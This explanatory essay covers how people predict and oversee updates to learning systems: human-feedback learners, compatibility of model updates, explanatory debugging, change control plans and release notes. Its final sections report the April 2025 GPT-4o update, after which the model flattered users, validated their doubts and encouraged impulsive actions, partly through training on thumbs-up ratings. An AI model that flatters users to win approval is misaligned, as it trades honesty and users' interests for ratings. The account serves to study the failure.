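|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green tiles | 4 | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest route | −4 | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it was not. Their feedback matched the advantage only approximately. A dog that repeats the detour has an advantage of zero, but people punished it anyway, perhaps for failing to improve. Their feedback to this dog did not differ reliably from their feedback to the dog that had got worse. The paper does not report how many people took part.

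The advantage also explains why praise fades. Once the dog takes the shortest route every time, that route's advantage is 10 − 10 = 0, so a teacher who bases feedback on the advantage will stop rewarding the dog for taking it.

### Feedback that goes straight into the policy

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learner for this kind of feedback, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). The learner has a policy with adjustable parameters θ, and each piece of feedback changes them directly:

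new θ = old θ + alpha × feedback × gradient of log p(action | situation, θ)

Reinforcement learning for language models uses almost the same formula as COACH, except that the algorithm subtracts the average score from each answer's score. COACH doesn't need this step, because a person who compares an action with the learner's usual behaviour gives feedback that is already relative to that behaviour.

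Suppose the robot chooses between staying and moving forward, and the log-odds of staying are 1, a probability of 73%. With alpha at 0.5, feedback of +1 adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.73) to the log-odds and raises the probability to 76%. Feedback of −1 lowers it to 70%. Another reward for staying makes staying more likely, however large the earlier rewards were, as a trainer would expect.

COACH also tolerates some generosity from teachers. If a teacher adds the same amount to their feedback for every action in a situation, the average update stays the same, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. But people may not be equally generous towards every action. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) uses TAMER to examine how a robot's appearance relates to people's bias towards positive feedback.

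In a test on the wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined earlier lessons, such as going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the test shows what COACH can do with an expert trainer, not how well other people could predict its updates.

An ordinary trainer might have assumed that COACH's +4 button just gave a larger reward than +1. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and COACH gave less credit to older decisions. The credit halved about every 0.45 seconds for feedback of +1 or −1, but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4. Pressing +4 therefore strengthened almost everything the robot had done in the lesson. Trainers could not have guessed this from the number, but a one-sentence explanation would have told them.

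COACH's convergence guarantee also has limits. It assumes suitable feedback and covers convergence only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can perform poorly with three plausible kinds of feedback, including advantages. They proposed an episodic version and proved that it converges with all three.

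More recent designs allow for changes in a teacher's standards. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) turns numerical feedback into comparisons between actions taken close together in time. Suppose a trainer scores two actions 3 and 5 in the first minute, but has become stricter by the tenth and scores the same actions 1 and 3. The second action still ranks higher, even though both scores have fallen. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still separates methods like TAMER, which replace a task reward with predicted human feedback, from COACH, which uses feedback to guide the policy's gradient.

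### Why the teacher chose this example

A person can also teach by choosing examples, and the choice itself carries information. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, designed a learner that uses it. In each round, the teacher picks the most helpful example from a small batch. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters to fit that example. The teacher-aware learner also compares it with the examples the teacher passed over:

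new w = old w + eta × pull of the chosen example + k × (pull of the chosen example − average pull of the batch)

Here w is the learner's parameter, eta is its step size, and an example's pull is how strongly and in which direction it would change w. The learner sets k higher if it assumes the teacher chooses more carefully.

Suppose the teacher wants to teach a slope of 2 to a learner whose estimate is 0. The batch contains two points on the line, (1, 2) and (0.5, 1). With half the squared error as the measure of fit, their pulls are 2 and 0.5, and the teacher chooses the first point. With eta at 0.1, an ordinary learner moves to 0.2. A teacher-aware learner that weights both points equally compares the chosen point's pull with the average, 1.25. If k is also 0.1, it moves a further 0.1 × (2 − 1.25) = 0.075, to 0.275. The teacher's choice of the point with the stronger pull suggests that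 the true slope is some distance from the learner's estimate.

To test this with people, Yuan and colleagues used five maps of 25 tiles, coloured to mark them as good, bad or neutral. In each round, participants saw the learner's current picture of the map and ten arrows, each showing the correct direction from one tile, and chose the arrow they thought would help most. Each person taught the same map to both kinds of learner, and the teacher-aware one learned significantly more on all five maps. It learned less from people than from a program that chose arrows the way its design assumed a teacher would, and it learned nothing from randomly chosen arrows.

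The learner needs a reasonably accurate model of its teacher. If the teacher chooses an example carelessly, the choice can mislead the learner, which looks for a reason behind it when there was none. As with inoculation prompting, an example's effect depends on its context as well as its content.

It is less clear that this makes updates easier to predict. Yuan and colleagues' program teacher assumes that it has an ordinary learner, so in the example it would expect an estimate of 0.2 and get 0.275, an error in a helpful direction. People could see the learner's progress on the map, but the experiment measured how much the learners improved and did not ask participants what they expected.

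### When an update breaks an expectation

TAMER, COACH and the teacher-aware learner all concern the effect of a single lesson. An overseer who has used a system for months also has expectations about where it succeeds and fails, and a developer can make many of these expectations wrong at once by replacing the system with a better version.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor's experience now misleads her about when to trust it.

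They measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 90, including only 70 of the original 80. Compatibility is 70 / 80, or 87.5%. The new model has corrected all 20 old mistakes but made ten new ones, so an overseer who had learned to trust the old model on those 80 cases will now be wrong about ten of them. This is the lowest score possible with these accuracies, because the new model makes only ten mistakes. Another model that was right on 90 cases could be right on all of the original 80 and score 100%.

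The score can also describe the effect of a correction. After a user corrected the two phishing detectors over a message from a bank, one began to let fake messages through. That detector would have the lower compatibility score when compared with its earlier version.

### A more accurate assistant and a worse team

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with an online game. Players had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also pass the object to a perfect solver, which earned them nothing. The correct labels were random, so nobody could get better at judging the objects. The only thing players could learn was when Marvin was wrong, for example, whenever an object was both blue and square.

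Marvin started with an accuracy of 80%. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised it to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, after which Marvin might be wrong only about small blue squares, for example. Others got an update that introduced new mistakes. The compatible update improved players' results. Players who got the incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern of mistakes.

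The payoffs made this outcome likely. A player who always knew when to trust Marvin would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the improvement was worth at most 15 cents, less than the cost of accepting one wrong answer. In a task with smaller penalties for mistakes or more rounds after the update, the more accurate model might have earned players more than the old one.

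This experiment is closer to an overseer's situation than most tests of trust, because the machine changed while people were using it. But the players did not cause the change, and the researchers observed whether players accepted Marvin's advice rather than asking them to predict an update.

### Language models that lose correct answers

In research on language models, a negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The example with 100 cases has ten negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide them by the 80 cases the old model got right, which gives 12.5%, or one minus the compatibility score. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, divide by all 100 cases and would report 10%.

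Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, while its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. In each of the five main comparisons, the new version failed at least 8% of the problems the old one had solved on a standard programming test. These failures were not limited to problems the old model had found hard, so an overseer could not find them by checking its least confident answers. Sheng and Lu also tried several measures of how much the model had changed, but none was best for every task and update.

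A negative flip can occur even when nobody replaces the language model. *FlipGuard* (2024) deals with flips caused by training a model on people's preferences. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures flips that follow when developers replace the component that finds documents for the model. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits how many correct answers a model may lose when developers add the ability to decline unanswerable questions.

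Echterhoff and colleagues reduce negative flips by training a small add-on for the new model, called a compatibility adapter. Training pushes the adapted model towards the new model's probabilities wherever it already predicts the correct next piece of text, and towards the old model's wherever it doesn't. This removed up to 40% of the negative flips, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Sheng and Lu sketch an alternative that sends risky questions back to the old model, but the developer then has to keep both models running. These studies scored models on benchmarks, so they don't show how much users would benefit.

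### The price of being predictable

A learner can be easy to predict because it is limited. TAMER considers only the next piece of feedback, which works well when the trainer can judge an action as it happens. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the method may need changes when an action's results are hidden or delayed. TAMER also suits tasks where people already know what good behaviour looks like. A learner that only predicts its trainer's approval is much less useful for finding strategies the trainer would not think of.

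Compatibility has a similar weakness, since a model that never changes scores 100%. To balance it against accuracy, Bansal and colleagues train the new model with an extra penalty:

training loss = ordinary loss + lambda × loss on cases the old model got right

Lambda sets the weight of the penalty on new mistakes. Suppose the model was right on 80 of 100 cases, each mistake adds 1 to the ordinary loss, and the developer can choose between two updates. The full update corrects all 20 old mistakes but makes ten new ones, so it is right on 90 cases. The cautious update corrects only six old mistakes and makes no new ones, so it is right on 86. The full update has a loss of 10 × (1 + lambda), and the cautious one has a loss of 14. With lambda above 0.4, training favours the cautious update, which leaves 14 old mistakes in place.

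Marvin's payoffs show how this choice could affect a user. The table assumes that the user accepts the advice in cases where they trust the model and passes on the others.

| Earnings per 100 cases | Full update | Cautious update |
|---|---|---|
| While the user still relies on experience of the old model | $1.20 | $3.20 |
| Once the user has learned where the new model is wrong | $3.60 | $3.44 |

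If learning the new pattern takes 100 cases, the full update costs the user $2.00 at first and then earns an extra 16 cents for every 100 cases. The user would need another 1,250 cases to make up the loss, or 500 if a wrong answer cost 4 cents instead of 16. Compatibility is therefore most valuable when mistakes are expensive and updates are frequent. A user who will keep the same version for years may be better off with the more accurate update.

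Bansal and colleagues simulated updates for models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. Ordinary retraining gave compatibility scores as low as 40%. They could raise the scores somewhat with little loss of performance, but raising them further reduced performance substantially. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tries to improve this trade-off by tailoring it to each user, since a new mistake matters little to someone who never sees that kind of case.

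Researchers disagree about whether an update should preserve old mistakes. Bansal and colleagues' penalty applies only to cases the old model got right. It worked better than training the new model to imitate the old one, which also copied the old model's mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues see some value in keeping the same mistakes when the new model would be wrong anyway, because users may have found ways to cope with them. That seems reasonable for mistakes that users always catch, but new users have no such experience, and long-standing users can't have learned to cope with mistakes they never noticed.

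The calculation with Marvin's payoffs also assumes that people learn of new mistakes only by making them. A warning could shorten this period, but Bansal and colleagues point out that developers may update a system too often to keep retraining its users, and that the changes are often impossible to summarise in a way people can understand.

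## Telling and showing overseers what an update will do

Designers can also change what the overseer knows about the learner without changing the learner itself. They can tell teachers what to do, show them how the learner reached an answer, let them sample its behaviour before and after a change, or publish a commitment about what will change. Each option gives the overseer a statement that could be wrong, so it also matters how the overseer would find out.

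### Four faces instead of seventeen

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) gave people instructions for teaching a particular learner without explaining how it worked. They call this teaching guidance. The instructions depend on the learner but not on the lesson, so a designer has to write them only once.

In the first experiment, people taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one. In one version, the faces had 16 features with two possible values each, and only the brows and mouth determined whether a face was angry. The robot kept track of every rule that fitted the examples so far, and answered "not sure" unless all of those rules agreed.

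For each of the 16 features, a rule can require either value or ignore the feature, so there are 3^16 (about 43 million) possible rules. The first angry face leaves 2^16 = 65,536 of them. The best second example is another angry face with all 14 irrelevant features reversed, which shows that none of them matters and leaves four rules. The teacher then shows a face that isn't angry because its brows are wrong, which leaves two rules, and one that isn't angry because its mouth is wrong, which leaves one.

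A teacher who reverses the irrelevant features one at a time needs 14 examples to achieve what the second face did, for a total of 17. This strategy was common among people without guidance. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that it would make sense with a human pupil, who might struggle to follow 14 changes at once.

The guidance broke the best method into steps, such as changing everything that doesn't matter for an angry face. Half of the 160 participants received it, and the other half did not, but the researchers promised a bonus to whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples. After the smallest number of examples that could teach the rule, robots with guided teachers classified 82% of all possible faces correctly, compared with 39% for the others. By the end, 41 of the 80 guided teachers had taught the complete rule, compared with 17 of the 80 without guidance.

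Cakmak and Thomaz think that explaining how the learner works would also help people teach, but that it would take too long and most people would still struggle to work out the best lesson from it. They gave no group such an explanation, so they didn't test this. They also didn't ask people to predict what the robot would learn from each face, so the study doesn't show whether those who followed the steps understood why the second face was so useful.

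Many of the guided teachers made mistakes without realising it. Only 17 of the 80 followed the steps perfectly, but 57 reported no problems. The hardest part was changing one relevant feature at a time, because people forgot which ones they had already changed. They could have caught their mistakes by testing the robot. After four correct examples, it should give a definite answer for every face, so a single "not sure" means that the teacher made a mistake or that the guidance doesn't suit this learner. A learner that guessed instead of answering "not sure" would not give such a clear warning.

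In a second experiment, 40 people read only the vaguer advice to vary the angry faces as much as possible and make the other faces almost angry. They taught better than people without guidance but worse than those who had the steps, and some did not know how many faces to show.

Similar advice improved teaching in two other tasks, recognising polar bears in photographs and recognising letters drawn with a mouse. In the polar bear task, participants were accurately told that the robot analysed the colours in each picture. Several guided teachers still chose a particular photograph of a panda as one the robot might confuse with a polar bear, although its colours were not especially close to those in the polar bear pictures. Despite the description, some teachers relied on their own sense of which animals look alike.

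### Correcting the reason as well as the answer

When a user corrects an answer, the learner finds out that it was wrong but not why. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, propose a method in which the system explains each prediction and the user corrects the explanation. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. It calculates:

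odds of hockey = (hockey messages / baseball messages) × (share of word 1 in hockey / share of word 1 in baseball) × the same ratio for each other word

share of a word = (added count + times the word appears in the folder) / (total of both for all words)

The added count is normally 1, so that a word missing from a folder doesn't reduce its probability to zero.

Suppose each folder contains 20 messages and 90 occurrences of the ten words that the program uses. "Ice" appears once in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. "Pitch" appears once in the hockey folder and five times in the baseball folder. A new message about a hockey manager's sales pitch contains "ice" and "pitch" once each. The odds of hockey are (2/1) × (2/6), or 2 to 3, so the program puts the message in the baseball folder with 60% confidence.

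The program shows the user both words, coloured by folder and sized by how much they favour one folder over the other, along with a chart of the folder sizes. The user sees that "pitch" has outweighed "ice", and drags a bar up to make "ice" more important for hockey. This raises the added count for "ice" in the hockey folder, say from 1 to 9. The program immediately recalculates its predictions, marks any message that has changed folder, and uses arrows to show where its confidence has risen or fallen. The user can then undo the change.

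The table compares this with simply labelling the message as hockey.

| | Chance that such a message is about hockey | How strongly "pitch" favours baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 40% | 3.0 to 1 |
| After labelling the message as hockey | 60% | 2.0 to 1 |
| After making "ice" more important for hockey | 74% | 3.2 to 1 |

Both corrections work for this message, but labelling it also weakens the link between "pitch" and baseball, so the next baseball message that mentions a pitch is more likely to end up in the wrong folder. Raising "ice" has a smaller side effect, which is to make every other word slightly less typical of hockey.

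### Better predictions and fewer labels

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Participants had 30 minutes to improve a classifier trained on ten labelled messages, and could label up to 1,185 more. Forty people used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations in which they could only label messages.

People with the full program labelled an average of 47 messages and made about 61 changes to the words or their importance. The others only labelled messages, 182 on average. The full program produced classifiers with an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for labelling alone. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the classifier finds.

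That advantage depended on the classifier using a short list of words. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, labelling alone did better (0.94 compared with 0.87). Correcting explanations improved the classifier more per action, but it did not beat a large number of labels when the classifier could make full use of them.

The researchers also tested people's mental models by showing them three training messages, then asking which folder the program would choose for 12 new messages and why. People who had used the full program scored 15.8 out of 24 for their reasons, compared with 10.4 for the others. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to the topic. But the researchers gave only the people who had used the full program a chart of the words that mattered for these messages, so some of them may have read the answers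 from the chart instead of remembering how the program worked.

Both groups did badly on questions where folder size decided the answer, scoring 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8. The first group had seen a chart of folder sizes beside every prediction, so people can fail to absorb even a complete explanation. The questions were about how the program would sort messages, not about the effect of a correction.

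A user of EluciDebug would usually notice quickly if a correction had an unexpected effect. If making "ice" more important moved baseball messages into the hockey folder, the program would mark each one, although the user might have to look through more than a thousand messages to find the marked ones. Kulesza and colleagues included an undo button partly because users in earlier studies had sometimes made a system's predictions worse.

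This works because the explanation shows the program's actual calculation. A developer could explain a neural network as if it were a simpler model, but Kulesza and colleagues warn that this makes the explanation less truthful. A user might then correct a reason the network never used, and the correction might have little effect or the wrong one.

Even an accurate display can mislead people if the learner can't use their corrections, as happened with Huang and colleagues' robot, which couldn't use shape. EluciDebug avoids this problem by letting users add missing words.

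### Sampling an update before accepting it

Besides reading explanations of how a machine works, an overseer could get some experience of an update in advance. Researchers have tried something similar with investment risk. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, compared four ways of telling people about a risky fund: numbers, sampled outcomes, a graph, and a "risk tool" that combined these formats. People who used the risk tool put more money into the risky fund on average.

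People who take more risk do not necessarily understand it better. They might invest more because the samples corrected an exaggerated fear of losses, or because they happened to see too few losses. The fund was also a fixed gamble, unlike a learner that will change.

A similar tool for updates might show a written statement of the change beside samples of the machine's behaviour before and after it. This proposed design is untested. For the phishing detector that a user corrected for flagging a genuine message from a bank, the statement would read, "The detector will no longer flag messages from this address." Before accepting the update, the user could press a button that draws a stored message and shows how both versions of the detector classify it.

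Suppose there are 1,000 stored messages and the correction changes the detector's decision on 12. Four are genuine messages from the bank, as described in the statement. The other eight are fakes that mention a bank account, and the detector now lets them through. If the user draws 20 different messages at random, there is a 78% chance that none of the 12 will appear and the update will seem to have changed nothing.

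A second button could draw only from the messages on which the two versions disagree. Three draws would reveal at least one of the eight fakes more than 98% of the time. But someone who used only this button might think the update had changed almost everything, so the tool should also state that the two versions disagree on 12 messages in 1,000.

The tool could reveal only changes that affect the stored messages. Like the garden preview, it would show the effect of one update but not how the detector would respond to the next. Language models are harder to check because they can give different answers to the same question even without an update. If a model reverses 5% of its decisions when rerun, 1,000 cases will produce about 50 changes unrelated to the update, which could easily hide 12 real ones. The developer would need to run each version several times on every case and compare how often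 the two versions gave each answer.

Researchers could test this idea by randomly giving people the statement, the samples or both, and asking them to predict how the updated detector would classify new messages. Some of the statements should be false, to test whether the samples help people notice.

### From a request to a change in the model

People who want a model changed often rely on someone else to change it. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) reviews how machine learning practitioners can turn requests from experts, such as doctors or public officials, into updates. An expert may comment on particular cases, as a radiologist does when labelling X-rays, or say something more general, such as which region of the image matters. With either kind of feedback, the practitioner can change the training data, the loss function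 (the measure of error that training reduces) or the set of models that training may choose from.

In one of their examples, an official wants a model that scores funding proposals to give a higher score when a project would serve more people. The practitioner could add training examples that show this pattern, or add a term to the training loss that penalizes breaking it, weighted by lambda like Bansal and colleagues' penalty on new mistakes. They could also consider only models whose scores never fall as the number of people served rises.

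The official might hear that the practitioner has "added the rule" in all three cases, but only the third guarantees that the model will follow it. Suppose the best-fitting model breaks the rule and has a penalty of 2, while the best model that always follows the rule has an ordinary loss 5 higher. Training will still produce the model that breaks the rule if lambda, the weight on the penalty, is below 2.5. With added examples, the model may follow the rule where the examples are plentiful and break it elsewhere.

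The official could check the result without understanding the mathematics. They could take a real proposal, increase only the number of people it would serve, and see whether the score falls. If the practitioner had promised a guarantee, one fall would disprove it. If the practitioner had added only examples or a penalty, the official would need to try many proposals to find out how often the model broke the rule.

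### Writing down the change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to a device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

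A predetermined change control plan includes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Manufacturers can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one, though some modifications still require an application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is advice, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

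Such a plan can reveal a mismatch before anyone uses the new version, because the manufacturer must define failure in advance. Suppose the maker of a skin lesion system plans to retrain it every six months and promises that each version will catch at least 90% of the melanomas in a set of test images. A version that caught 88% would fail, even if it improved in other ways.

But a version that passes a test like this can still surprise the doctors who use it by missing melanomas that the old version caught, just as the incompatible update to Marvin surprised its players. A plan could guard against this by also setting a minimum compatibility score, and it could list examples of the new mistakes for the doctors to learn from.

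### A specification and a model can change separately

Some AI developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec, and its *Model Release Notes* list four revisions of it between September 2025 and August 2026. The first changed which instructions take priority when they conflict. The December revision added principles for conversations with teenagers. The latest clarified how a model should respond to false premises and added a section on being clear about its capabilities and limits.

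These revisions change a description of the intended behaviour. The model changes only when developers train it further, replace it, or alter the instructions or settings it runs with. OpenAI lists revisions of the Model Spec and updates to its models as separate entries, so a revision that extends the Spec to cover false premises does not mean that the model began to handle them differently that day.

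A model can also move away from its specification while the text stays the same. An overseer would discover this only by testing the model against the specification. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of honesty or their interests, but OpenAI had no such test for it when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Good test results and an uneasy feeling

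OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI said the model would save memories differently, be better at science and mathematics, and guide conversations more actively towards productive results. A user who read this description would have had no reason to expect more flattery.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem quickly, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

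OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

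A simplified example shows how two harmless changes can cause trouble together. Suppose the reward for an answer is:

reward = (1 − v) × main score + v × user rating

Suppose an honest answer has a main score of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.5, while a flattering one has a main score of 0.6 and a user rating of 0.9. If the user rating has weight v and the main score has weight 1 − v, the honest answer leads by 0.2 − 0.6v. Either of two changes alone would raise v from 0 to 0.2, leaving the honest answer ahead by 0.08. Making both changes would raise v to 0.4 and put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, so training would make flattery more likely. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

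OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some expert testers who spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the measurements over these impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial with users was poorly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on a signal from the same kind of rating. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial, so a good result could not show whether the model had become more helpful or only more agreeable.

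One case can't establish that experience is a better guide to an update than measurement. The testers' impressions gave OpenAI a reason to look further, but the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The users in the trial also had experience of the model, and they liked it. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

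A test based on the Model Spec could have combined the two kinds of evidence. For example, OpenAI could have asked the old and new models each factual question twice, once from a user who believed the answer was yes and once from a user who believed it was no. If the old model changed its answer to match the user in 10% of pairs and the new one did so in 30%, OpenAI would have had a measurement to support the testers' vague unease. This test would cover only one form of sycophancy and might miss a model that stuck to the facts but encouraged a user's anger.

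### Release notes that users can check

OpenAI also admitted to poor communication. It did not proactively announce the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little information about them. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials went well, and to explain known limitations when announcing smaller updates.

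OpenAI's later notes only partly reflect its promise about limitations. A June 2025 update to voice conversations came with a warning about lower audio quality and unexpected changes in tone and pitch. But the five entries for updates to its Instant models between January and May 2026 describe improvements in style or quality and mention no known problems with the new behaviour. OpenAI may have found none, or may have described them elsewhere.

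The entries also differ in how easily a user could check them. In March 2026, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". A user could check this by asking the same questions before and after the update and counting the phrases. In February, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant would be more "measured and grounded in tone". This is harder to check, because two users could read the same replies and disagree about whether the tone had changed in that way.

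A description of an update can be easy to check and still cover only the change the developer intended. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of o4-mini meant to improve the length of replies, then withdrew it in less than a week because automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. Someone who checked only reply length would have missed the problem.

Sometimes even the developer doesn't know that a model has changed. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two of its settings, and accidentally reduced a third setting, Extended, as well. Until OpenAI corrected the mistake on 4 February, people who chose Extended got less thinking time than before under the same label. They could have detected the change by timing the same questions each week, but only if they had started before 10 January.
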